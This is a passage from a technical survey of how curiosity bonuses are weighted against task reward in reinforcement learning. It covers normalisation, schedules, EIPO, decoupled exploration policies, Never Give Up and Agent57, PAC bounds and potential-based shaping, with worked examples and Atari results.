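Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) use an extreme version in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. They subtract the average bonus of the current batch of experience, divide by the batch's standard deviation and set negative results to zero. If every prediction error became a thousand times smaller, the bonuses would hardly change, because the more surprising steps in each batch would still earn a reward. In their experiments, the bonus of agents with a fixed λ stayed roughly constant throughout training.

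The task reward needs a scale too. For Atari, Burda and colleagues clipped it to between −1 and 1. Clipping is simple, but it removes differences in reward size that a task may depend on. In RiverSwim, it would reduce both the small reward at the left end and the far larger reward at the right end to 1, so the agent would gain nothing by swimming against the current.

Chen and colleagues instead divided the task reward by the standard deviation of its running discounted sum. This preserves the differences, but the balance between the two rewards can shift as the agent improves. Suppose the only task reward is 1, it arrives at random about once in 10,000 steps, and γ is 0.99. The standard deviation is then about 0.07, so the reward is scaled to about 14. Once the agent earns it every 100 steps on average, the standard deviation is about 0.7 and the same reward is scaled to only about 1.4.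 With λ unchanged, the bonus now counts ten times as much relative to each success.

### Separate estimates and separate discounts

A return is a sum, so an agent can estimate its future task reward and its future bonus separately and add the results. Burda and colleagues gave their RND agent one output for each estimate, which they call value heads, so that it can discount the two rewards at different rates.

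In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising the task discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 while leaving the bonus at 0.99 greatly improved the score. Raising the bonus discount factor to 0.999 as well lowered the score. The opening example may explain this, since the limit on λ is about 0.1 with 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus, but about 0.01 with 0.999 for both. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms at 0.999 than at 0.99, which fits this explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the results differed a great deal when Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten runs instead of five.

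Two value heads also let the two rewards treat the end of a game differently. Burda and colleagues let the bonus return continue past "game over", because an agent whose bonus stopped at death would be too cautious to try a risky jump to a secret room, even though a player who dies trying loses only the time it takes to play back to that point. The task return has to stop at game over, since otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. Agents whose bonus return continued found more rooms but had similar scores. When both returns stopped at game over, a single value head did slightly better than two.

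If the bonus and the task reward have different discount factors, the agent's preferences can reverse as it moves. Suppose a side room holds a weighted bonus of 20, and entering it means missing a task reward of 10 that lies 20 steps beyond. From 200 steps away, the bonus is worth 20 × 0.99^200, or 2.7, and the task reward is worth 10 × 0.999^220, or 8.0, so the agent prefers to pass the room. At the door, the bonus is worth 20 and the task reward 9.8, so it prefers to enter. With one discount factor for both rewards, the ranking would be the same from every distance.

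### Lowering the weight over time

Many designers start with a high weight and reduce it on a fixed schedule, hoping the agent will explore first and concentrate on the task later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) discusses a method called PIES that lowers the weight to zero. This removes the bonus from the final objective, but the agent then trains without it for part of the time, so the designer has to decide when the agent no longer needs the bonus.

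A fixed schedule takes no account of what the agent has found. Suppose λ falls linearly from 0.5 to zero over ten million steps. In the opening example with γ = 0.99, staying with the bonus remains the best policy for the first 8.4 million steps. Most of the training is wasted if the agent could have found the goal after one million steps. If the goal is hard to find, the agent has only 1.6 million steps left to look for it, while the bonus shrinks to zero.

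Lowering λ also doesn't erase what the agent has already learned. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a new weight affects only future rewards, while earlier bonuses persist in the agent's value estimates. At λ = 0.5, the agent in the example would value staying at 50. If the bonus then stopped and each visit moved the estimate a tenth of the way to zero, the estimate would still be about 17 after ten visits. A place the agent rarely revisits can keep its inflated value much longer. Separate value heads avoid this problem if the agent applies λ only when it adds the two estimates, because a new weight then takes effect at once.

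*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that existing bonuses do not specify how their weight should change during training, and uses evolutionary search to find a schedule.

### A bonus that shrinks is a moving target

Even with a fixed weight, most bonuses change while the agent learns. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) explain why this is a problem in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*. Standard algorithms assume that the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of rewards. Under a 1/√n bonus, the reward for entering the same room shrinks with each visit, and the agent cannot tell from its observation how large the reward will be.

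At a fork between two identical corridors, the better choice is the corridor the agent has visited less. A policy that observes only the fork can favour one side or pick at random, but it can't switch when the visit counts change. The counts are a hidden part of the state, so the agent faces a partially observable problem, and the best policy for such a problem generally needs memory.

Their remedy, SOFE, gives the agent the missing information. Along with the usual observation, the policy receives the table of visit counts or, for E3B, the matrix C, which summarises the features seen so far in the episode. The bonus is then a fixed function of what the agent can see, but the set of states is much larger because every visit changes the counts. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect neural networks to cope better with larger inputs than with rewards that keep changing.

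One test of this used a maze where the goal was 75 coordinated actions away. Agents without a bonus never reached it. PPO, PPO with memory, and A2C came close to the best possible score only when they could see the counts. The agent with memory benefited too, although it could in principle keep count itself. In *Procgen-Maze*, where the maze and its appearance change every episode, E3B reached the goal consistently only with the added information.

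The results were less clear in DeepSea, where SOFE was compared with a method that trains a separate policy for exploration. With DQN, SOFE did better on the three largest versions of the task, with 0.42 against 0.10 on the largest, but with A2C it did worse on four of the five versions. The claim that SOFE does better on the harder versions is therefore supported mainly by the DQN results.

SOFE also doesn't set the weight. It helps an agent pursue the mixed objective more effectively, but that is no use if the weight makes the wrong policy score highest on that objective. SOFE is hard to apply to RND, where the part of the bonus that changes is an entire predictor network rather than a compact table.

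### Making the task reward a constraint

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the weighted sum as the solution to a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises task reward while achieving a desired level of exploration. Choosing λ then amounts to choosing that level, which a designer can rarely know in advance. Chen and colleagues put the constraint on the task reward instead:

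maximise J_mixed(π), subject to J_task(π) = max J_task

The agent may explore any amount as long as it earns as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. In the opening example, this requirement rules out staying with the bonus for any value of λ.

To enforce the constraint, the method adds a penalty for any shortfall in task reward, multiplied by a number α that is zero or larger. With the original bonus weight set to 1, the agent's reward at each step becomes

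(1 + α) · r_task + r_bonus

Dividing this objective by 1 + α gives the mixed objective with a bonus weight of 1/(1 + α). The weight is about 0.67 at the starting value of α = 0.5 and 0.1 at α = 9. The agent in the example would give up the bonus only if α exceeded about 11.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so the working algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), estimates it with a second policy. The mixed policy learns from both rewards, and the task policy serves as the standard for the constraint. Training alternates between two stages:

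1. The mixed policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the task policy.
2. The task policy acts, and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the mixed policy.

A stage ends when its objective stops improving. After each second stage, the algorithm updates α:

α ← α − step size · [ J_task(mixed policy) − J_task(task policy) ]

If the mixed policy gets less task reward than the task policy, the bracket is negative, so α rises and the bonus gets less weight. The bonus gets more weight if the mixed policy gets more task reward, since exploration is then helping with the task.

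Each policy learns from experience the other collected. This works only while the two behave similarly, so the updates limit how much they can differ. Switching stages at every iteration hurt performance, probably because neither policy had enough time to improve. Chen and colleagues also found it hard to fit a value estimate that included the weight α, because α kept changing, so they used an estimate without it.

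On the small map described earlier, EIPO earned more task reward than both the RND agent and the task-only agent. α fell for about the first half-million steps, giving the bonus more weight. It levelled off around the time the agent found the task reward, then rose after about a million steps.

The practical version is weaker than the constraint it comes from, because the mixed policy is compared with a task policy that may have settled for a small reward. In RiverSwim, a mixed policy that starts to swim upstream gives up the steady reward at the left end, so α would rise and discourage the attempt before it could succeed. Forbes and colleagues object that EIPO does not in general guarantee that the best policies stay the best, and that it needs extra networks, settings and optimisation steps.

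### Results on 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game and about 49 million frames per run (twice that for *Montezuma's Revenge*). Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method outscores a randomly chosen run of another on the same game, with ties counting as half.

RND beat task-only training with a probability of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding the bonus gave no overall advantage. EIPO beat task-only training with a probability of 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67), and beat RND with a steadily decreasing bonus weight with a probability of 0.59. An agent that kept its two policies similar but had no constraint on task reward did no better than RND with normalised task reward.

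The measure counts how often a method wins, not by how much. The table gives average scores for some of the games. The last three columns use normalised task reward.

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, fixed weight | RND, falling weight | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
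| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| Asterix | 14,313 | 14,113 | 16,873 | 20,078 | 12,472 |

In *Elevator Action*, the ordinary RND agent lost most of its score because of the bonus, and EIPO recovered all of it. In *Gopher*, by contrast, RND more than doubled the task-only score, but normalising the task reward eliminated the gain, and EIPO, which also normalises it, finished below task-only training. Chen and colleagues write that EIPO matches or outperforms task-only training in all games, but its average score is lower in about a dozen of them, often by a small margin.

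A separate comparison on the 30 games where RND had beaten task-only training checked whether EIPO does worse when a bonus helps. EIPO had the highest mean score relative to task-only PPO, but almost all of that mean comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where dividing by a baseline of 0.2 produces a ratio of more than 10,000. The medians are more informative, at 1.22 for RND and 1.13 for EIPO. EIPO therefore seems to lose part of the gain in a typical game in this group, although selecting games where RND had done well biases the comparison towards RND.

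### No single weight worked

The 61-game comparison used a single bonus weight λ for RND, the one that had worked best across games. To see whether tuning would close the gap, Chen and colleagues tried five weights in each of six games, from a bonus far smaller than the task reward to one far larger. The weight that made the two rewards about equal was 5 in *Venture* and *Time Pilot*, 23 in *James Bond* and 388 in *Enduro*. None of the five settings improved results consistently. Making the rewards about equal helped a great deal in *James Bond* but lowered the score in *Yars' Revenge*. EIPO did better than RND even when RND had its own λ for each game.

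The strangest results came from *James Bond*, where the agent with λ = 50 outscored the one with λ = 0.1. The game is easy to explore, so a small bonus should have been safest. At the default λ = 1, the bonus was only about 1/23 the size of the task reward, yet the agent scored less than a third as much as one trained on the task reward alone. Normalising the task reward restored the score, even though it makes the bonus relatively larger in a game like this. Chen and colleagues use *James Bond* as an example of a bonus that hurts, but these results don't look like the effect of too much curiosity. The scale of the rewards may have disturbed learning in some other way.

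"Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization" concludes that the bonus's weight has to change during training. In most games α rose over time, but in *Carnival* it fell late in training, as the score jumped, so a schedule that only lowers the bonus's weight would have been wrong there. But comparing EIPO with RND doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weight, because EIPO also adds a second policy.

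EIPO's gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with ICM in six games, keeping the same starting α and step size. In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes in bright colours when the player dies, so ICM gives a large bonus for dying. EIPO narrowed the gap to task-only training but didn't close it. It did poorly in *Enduro*, which they attribute to its inability to switch the bonus off completely, because 1/(1 + α) shrinks as α grows but never reaches zero. A method that sets λ automatically still has settings of its own, and the ones that suited RND may not have suited ICM.

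### Learning the weight from task reward

Other methods also try to derive the weight from the agent's results. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that learns the bonus itself. After the policy is updated on the sum of both rewards, the algorithm works out how a slightly different bonus would have changed the resulting task return, and adjusts the bonus to increase that return. Performance improved in most of the test environments. But the method still multiplied the learned bonus by a weight, λ. For the Atari games, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ between 0.003 and 0.05, together with four values of another weight, and reported the best results.

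Nguyen and Nguyen train a small network to set a bonus weight between 0.1 and 2 for each state, so that the weighted bonus correlates with the task reward that follows. If surprises in one part of a maze tend to come before success, the network raises the bonus there and lowers it elsewhere. They compared this with five fixed weights and with plain PPO on five MiniGrid tasks, averaging over five runs. In four of the tasks, their agent learned faster early on and its results varied less between runs.

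In the fifth task, a large empty room, the learned weights stayed near their starting value. The agent saw almost no task reward until it reached the goal, so the bonus had nothing to correlate with. The method is therefore least useful before the agent's first success, when the agent depends most on the bonus.

A correlation also stays the same if all the weights double, so it can show where the bonus should count for more but not how large it should be overall. Nguyen and Nguyen set the overall size by hand, with an additional factor of 0.001. They don't make clear whether the agents with fixed weights used this factor too. If not, the bonus had at least 50 times more weight for those agents than for the adaptive ones, and the comparison is weak evidence of what adapting the weight to the state does.

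A simpler rule ties the weight to how well the agent is doing. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for teams of agents, lowering the weight along an S-shaped curve as the team's average return improves. The designer has to choose a reference return that sets where the drop occurs. If it is too low, the team stops exploring once it has found a mediocre solution. If it is too high, the bonus keeps its full weight after the team has found the best solution.

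Searching for good weights by hand soon becomes impractical with several bonuses. Five candidate weights for each of four bonuses make 625 combinations, before any repeated runs. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) proposes a system that learns which bonuses to apply and when, so the designer only has to list rewards that might be useful. The system generally performed better as the list grew, while SOL, a method it was compared with, performed worse.

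## Training one policy to explore and another to do the task

The weight λ is hard to set because one policy has to both explore and do the task. A designer can divide this work between two policies. The exploration policy acts in the environment and pursues the bonus, and its experience is recorded. The task policy learns from that experience, using only the task reward. The designer keeps only the task policy.

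This requires off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from experience that another has gathered. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, can do this. It estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and moves each estimate towards the target

r_task + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over its actions a′

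The target depends on what happened after the action, so it is the same whether or not a bonus led the agent to take it.

In the example with a goal 20 steps away, staying put was the best single policy at λ = 0.5. Suppose the exploration policy reaches the goal a few times before it starts staying put to collect the bonus. Q-learning passes the task reward of 10 back along the recorded route, discounted by 1% per step, so heading for the goal is worth 8.2 at the start. Waiting one step first is worth only 8.1. The task policy therefore goes to the goal, whatever the value of λ.

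### What the task policy can't learn

A separate task policy keeps the bonus from biasing the final policy, but it doesn't help an exploration policy that is stuck at a noisy TV. If the exploration policy spends 95% of a million steps there, only 50,000 steps remain for everything else. If it never reaches the goal, the task policy has no success to learn from.

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) describes a maze that produces such useless data. Each episode had a new layout, and every piece of wall changed colour at random at every step. An agent trained on an RND bonus learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode. But it had no need to explore further, since even moving back and forth between two cells kept producing new colour patterns. The experiment had no task reward, but a task policy trained on this experience would have learned very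 little about the maze.

### Acting on the product of both policies

Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why bonuses do badly when experience is scarce. A single policy trained on both rewards stays biased until the bonus has faded, which may take longer than the whole training run. It also adapts too slowly to a bonus that keeps changing. If the learner updates only between episodes, the agent may go to the most novel state and stay there for the rest of the episode, long after that state has stopped being novel. A replay buffer adds to the delay if it keeps each bonus at its original value.

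Their method, DEEP, trains the exploration policy on a count-based bonus alone and recalculates the bonus whenever it reuses a stored step. The exploration policy also learns faster than usual, which would be risky for a policy that someone meant to keep. During training, the agent chooses actions in proportion to the product of the two policies:

P(action) ∝ π_task(action) · π_explore(action)

Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the exploration policy gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to add up to one gives 0.33, 0.64 and 0.03. The agent mostly takes the second action, which has a moderate probability under both policies, and rarely takes the third, which is likely under the exploration policy but very unlikely under the task policy. Before the first success, the task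 policy has not learned to favour any action, so the exploration policy largely determines what the agent does. Multiplying the policies should therefore make a noisy TV less distracting once the agent has found task reward, but not before.

Whitney and colleagues tested DEEP with soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm for continuous control that keeps its actions somewhat random. They used four simulated control tasks, each in its original form and in a harder form with sparse rewards and a narrower range of starting positions, and averaged each result over eight runs. In the original tasks, adding a bonus to the reward clearly hurt SAC in two, while DEEP did as well as SAC alone or slightly better. In the harder versions, the added bonus helped in two tasks and hurt in two, and DEEP learned fastest.

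They also tried an agent that estimated the two rewards separately but had a single policy that maximised their sum. It never did better than the agent with an ordinary bonus, so estimating the rewards separately doesn't seem to be enough. But DEEP also adapts its exploration policy faster than the ordinary agent, and the comparison doesn't show how much of its gain comes from the faster adaptation.

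In a long simulated corridor with a small reward near the start and a larger one at the far end, SAC settled for the small reward, while DEEP found the small reward and then moved on to the larger one. When the corridor instead had a single tiny goal close to the start, SAC found it sooner by moving at random than DEEP did by covering the corridor systematically.

### The weight still affects the data

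In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) still trained the exploration policy on a mix of task reward and curiosity bonus, and only that policy acted in the environment. Their design therefore still has a bonus weight, and they tested nine values between 0.01 and 100.

In the smallest version of DeepSea, two of the three decoupled agents came close to the best possible return at almost every bonus weight. Single-policy agents were more sensitive to the weight, especially when it was large. Two of the decoupled agents also worked well whether the bonus faded quickly or slowly, across a wide range of speeds.

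The results were much less stable in Hallway, a task that Schäfer and colleagues designed so that exploration and task reward conflict. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches a goal cell and another 1 each time it has stayed there for ten steps. It loses 0.01 for each step it stays, so ten steps earn a net 0.90. But the task policy can learn this only if the exploration policy stays for ten steps in a row, and a novelty bonus draws the exploration policy away from cells it has already visited. No agent learned much at very small or very large bonus weights, and two decoupled agents were only slightly more robust than the rest. Many agents learned to reach the goal but then moved back and forth between it and the next cell.

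The table compares agents at λ = 1, all with a count-based bonus except in the first column. A2C, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly. It also trained the exploration policy in both decoupled agents. The scores are averages over all of training and over five runs, so they reflect how fast an agent learns as well as how good its final policy is. The numbers in the Hallway row labels are the numbers of cells before and after the goal.

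| Task | A2C, no bonus | A2C, one policy | Separate task policy, A2C | Separate task policy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSea 14 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea 20 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea 24 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| DeepSea 30 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hallway 10 + 0 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| Hallway 10 + 10 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
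| Hallway 20 + 0 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Hallway 20 + 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway 30 + 0 | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| Hallway 30 + 30 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

With A2C as the learner, the separate task policy scored higher than the single policy in four tasks and lower in six, though two of those differences were only 0.01. Its largest gains were in the longest hallways, where the bonus had lowered the single policy's score below that of the agent without a bonus. Schäfer and colleagues report that in some of the harder tasks, decoupled agents reached high returns with up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy agents. These results support decoupling more as protection against a badly chosen bonus weight than as a way to raise scores.

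### Learning from someone else's experience

The DQN task policy did well in DeepSea but had a negative score in every version of Hallway. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that inconsistent results like these come from the difference between the situations in the training data and those the task policy would reach on its own.

Q-learning can leave an overestimated value uncorrected if the task policy never acts. Suppose a state has one well-tested action with a value of 0.8 and one untried action with a true value of 0. If the network's estimate for the untried action is 0.9, the Q-learning target uses that estimate because it is the maximum, and the error spreads to earlier states. An agent that followed its own policy would try the action and find out that the estimate was wrong, but here the error remains until the exploration policy happens to try the action.

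Learners such as A2C have a different problem. They normally learn from their own recent actions, so data from another policy need a correction called an importance weight:

ρ = π_task(a | s) / π_explore(a | s)

If the task policy would take an action with probability 0.9 and the exploration policy takes it with probability 0.01, the weight is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so one lucky or unlucky outcome counts as much as 90 ordinary ones. With the probabilities reversed, the weight is about 0.01 and the experience has almost no effect on learning. In DeepSea, Schäfer and colleagues saw several sudden drops in return that seemed to coincide with unstable weights. Retrace, a method that limits large weights, gave similar results.

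Limiting the weights also slows learning in methods that use rewards several steps ahead. When the recorded agent does something the task policy would not do, the later rewards are poor evidence of how well the task policy would do, so Retrace reduces their influence. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, found that this discarded too much information. Leaving out the correction made learning more efficient in many tasks with frequent rewards, but performance got worse as the data came from policies less similar to the one being trained.

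Their compromise keeps using later rewards as long as the recorded action's estimated value is close enough to that of the best action. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, an action worth 9.2 would pass if the best were worth 10. But this test relies on value estimates, which are least reliable where there is little data, and no correction can make up for missing experience.

Another remedy is to keep the two policies similar. Schäfer and colleagues added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which made returns less variable. The penalty was especially useful when the exploration policy trained on the bonus alone. Without the penalty, the two policies diverged more. The task policy still solved the small DeepSea, even though the exploration policy never reached a high return there. In Hallway, the task policy did worse without the penalty. However, the penalty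 adds another weight to set, and a stronger penalty brings the design closer to having a single policy.

Since the task policy doesn't act during training, the designer has to test it separately. Schäfer and colleagues ran eight test episodes after every 1,000 training episodes, which adds less than 1% to the number of episodes. If the test return is far below the policy's value estimates, the estimates are probably based on too little data.

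### A family of policies with different weights

The agent in *Never Give Up* has 32 policies, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3. They share one network, which receives the policy's number as an input. The bonus is episodic novelty multiplied by an RND factor, so it never disappears permanently, and a single policy would always pursue it to some extent. After training, the designers use the policy with a weight of 0.

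Two policies would have been enough in principle. The designers used more because the most exploratory policy may behave very differently from the task policy, and training is more efficient with intermediate policies that each differ only slightly from the next.

In *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent with a single exploratory policy averaged −9.4, while the task policy from the family of 32 averaged 19.6. The family also raised the average in *Private Eye* from about 60,600 to 100,000, but lowered it in *Breakout* from 864 to 533. The researchers think what the shared network learns from the bonus still interferes slightly with the task policy.

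By default, each policy in this agent learned only from its own episodes. When half of the training data came from other policies, average results on three hard games were slightly worse. The task policy therefore seems to have benefited mainly from the shared network. This makes the agent a less direct test of learning from another policy's data than the other designs.

*Never Give Up* gave every policy the same share of episodes, even if some contributed little. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a bandit, a rule that favours whichever option has recently done best while still trying the others. Before each episode, the bandit chooses a policy by comparing their task returns over the last 160 episodes. It makes half of its choices at random, so each of the 32 policies should still get at least one episode in 64 on average. Agent57 also uses separate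 networks to estimate task reward and bonus.

Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard Atari set, although it needed 78 billion frames to do so. Its bandit selects a policy for each episode based on the policy's own task return, without measuring how much the other policies learn from its data. A policy that finds new places but earns no task reward there may therefore get few episodes just when its discoveries would be useful.

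The bandit also chooses which policy to use after training, and it may not choose the one with the smallest bonus weight. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most exploratory policy in *Never Give Up* scored higher than the task policy. Scores above 16,000 require the agent to reach the second level, which takes many moves that bring no immediate reward and sometimes can't be undone. The task policy had trouble learning such a long sequence. The exploration policy is therefore worth testing on the task before it is discarded.

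Kapturowski and colleagues later reached the human benchmark in all 57 games with 390 million frames, about 200 times fewer than Agent57. Their agent, MEME, trains the whole family of policies on every recorded episode. Half of the training signal goes to the policy that acted, and the other half is an average over all policies. This suggests that sharing data can work, but MEME also has a different network, a different off-policy correction and better scaling of the value estimates, and the overall result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

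### Exploring first and learning later

Go-Explore, an algorithm by Ecoffet and colleagues, explores first and trains a policy for the task afterwards. In the first phase, it builds an archive of promising states and the routes to them, and returns to those states to explore further. In the second, it trains a policy on the best routes until the policy also succeeds when the game varies at random. The first phase needs no curiosity bonus, so no bonus can bias the policy trained in the second.

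Go-Explore's archive needs a rule for which states count as the same, much as a novelty bonus does. Kapturowski and colleagues point out that Go-Explore's method of shrinking the screen image is highly specific to Atari. On a different task, a poor rule could fill the archive with irrelevant variations or merge places that the agent needs to tell apart.

### A score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge

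The strongest evidence against decoupling seems to come from Chen and colleagues, who included a decoupled agent in their Atari comparison. On the 30 games where RND had beaten task reward alone, the decoupled agent's mean score was 1.54 times that of PPO without a bonus. A single-policy agent with the same bonus and the same normalised task reward had a mean of 427.

As with EIPO's mean, almost all of this gap comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the single-policy agent scored 2,500 points and the decoupled agent scored 0. Because PPO without a bonus scored close to zero there, those 2,500 points add about 417 to the single-policy agent's mean. The medians were 1.05 for the single policy and 1.00 for the decoupled agent, with overlapping confidence intervals. In *Venture*, another game with rare rewards, the decoupled agent scored slightly higher (1,439 points against 1,349).

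In *Elevator Action*, the decoupled agent scored 42,557, more than three times as much as the single policy and almost as much as PPO without a bonus. This is the expected result if a separate task policy prevents distraction. In *Boxing*, however, the decoupled agent scored 1.9 and the single policy scored 79.9, so decoupling can fail in a game where reward is easy to find.

The decoupled agent used PPO and penalised the exploration policy for moving away from the task policy. Schäfer and colleagues' design lets the two policies differ freely, and they had tried such a penalty only as an addition to it. The penalty may explain the score of zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Until the agent finds the first reward, the task policy has nothing to learn from, so its actions probably stay close to random. The penalty would then pull the exploration policy towards random actions, making it harder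 to complete the long sequence of exact moves that leads to the reward. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, for instance by removing the penalty.

Their comparison also provides little evidence about designs that learn from a replay buffer or have many policies. In *Never Give Up*, the task policy from the family of 32 averaged about 10,400 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,300 for a similar learner without a bonus. But those agents trained for 35 billion frames, more than 350 times as many as Chen and colleagues used for that game.

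## Whether the final policy is still the best one for the task

An agent with only one policy trains it on the sum of the task reward and the curiosity bonus. The best policy for that sum is also the best one for the task if the bonus fades to zero. The same can hold while the bonus lasts, if the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount.

### How fast a count bonus may fade

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent that builds a model of its environment from experience. When planning in that model, it adds a bonus of β/√n to the reward for each action, where n is the number of times it has taken that action in that state. With high probability, this agent acts almost as well as the best policy on all but a limited number of steps, and the limit grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.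 This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. As *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) explains, it concerns the number of time steps on which the algorithm is not near-optimal. It doesn't restrict when those steps occur, so mistakes can still come late.

The bonus uses a square root because the typical error in an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose lever A always pays 0.5, and lever B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so B is better on average. After n pulls, the typical error in B's observed average is 0.49/√n. If B pays only three times in its first ten pulls, which happens about 4% of the time, its observed average is 0.3. A bonus of 1/√n raises B's score to 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62. The agent may prefer A for a while, but A's bonus shrinks with every pull, and after 75 pulls of A the agent tries B again.

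With a bonus of 1/n, the agent values B at only 0.4, because the bonus has become smaller than the error it was meant to offset. The agent never values A below 0.5, and its value for B doesn't change unless it pulls B, so it never pulls B again.

A larger β would fix the problem here, but not in every task. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) shows this for bonuses of at most β/n^p, with any β and any power p above one half. For each such bonus, there is a task where the agent has a probability above 0.15 of falling short of the best policy by a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps.

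Kolter and Ng nevertheless propose a 1/n bonus, because they measure their agent against a different standard, the Bayes-optimal agent, and it comes close to that standard. The Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior belief about which environments are likely and explores only as much as that belief justifies. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21, and going to look at a nearby bush subtracts 5. The bush has better food in one world out of ten. If the caterpillar discounts future rewards heavily, the Bayes-optimal choice is to stay, so in that one world it never finds the better food.

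Kolter and Ng call the exploration of PAC methods "extremely cautious", and their own method, which uses a 1/n bonus, is much greedier. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), their method found the best policy in a small test called Chain with less experience than a PAC method needed. It learns faster in the tasks that the prior makes likely, but it lacks the PAC guarantee of near-optimal behaviour in every task.

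Both guarantees assume exact counts over a finite number of states and actions, and a planner that re-solves the learned model as the agent learns. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) note that this repeated planning takes too much computation for large problems. A deep agent uses pseudo-counts or RND errors instead of exact counts, so the bonus for a state can shrink before the agent has visited it. It also uses value estimates instead of solving a model, and these estimates change in many states at once and lag behind a shrinking bonus.

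Designers also don't choose β as the proofs require. Kolter and Ng's guarantee uses β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, so planning 100 steps ahead requires β = 20,000. Bellemare and colleagues used 0.05 for Atari. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the two bonuses have different forms, but a β found by trial and error has no guarantee.

### A bonus that can't change the ranking

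In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of added reward that doesn't have to fade. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves, it receives

F = γφ(next state) − φ(state)

in addition to the task reward. The sum of these rewards over T steps, with the usual discounting, is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

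The sum telescopes because γφ(s₁) and every later term except the last appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If φ is bounded and the agent continues forever, the last term, γ^T φ(s_T), shrinks to zero. Only −φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, so the same policies remain optimal.

Suppose an agent can move between a state with φ = 1 and a state with φ = 5, and γ is 0.9. Moving to the second state earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, and moving back earns 0.9 × 1 − 5 = −4.1. The second bonus comes one step later, so a full loop is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 4.1 = −0.19, and looping forever is worth −0.19/(1 − 0.81) = −1. Staying in the first state forever earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 per step, which also adds up to −1 after discounting. The bonus therefore gives no policy an advantage over another, whether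 the agent loops, waits or does anything else.

Without the negative half, the agent would receive 3.5 each time it went up and nothing when it went back, so circling endlessly would bring a high return of 18.4. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recalls a simulated bicycle from 1998 that received a reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without ever arriving.

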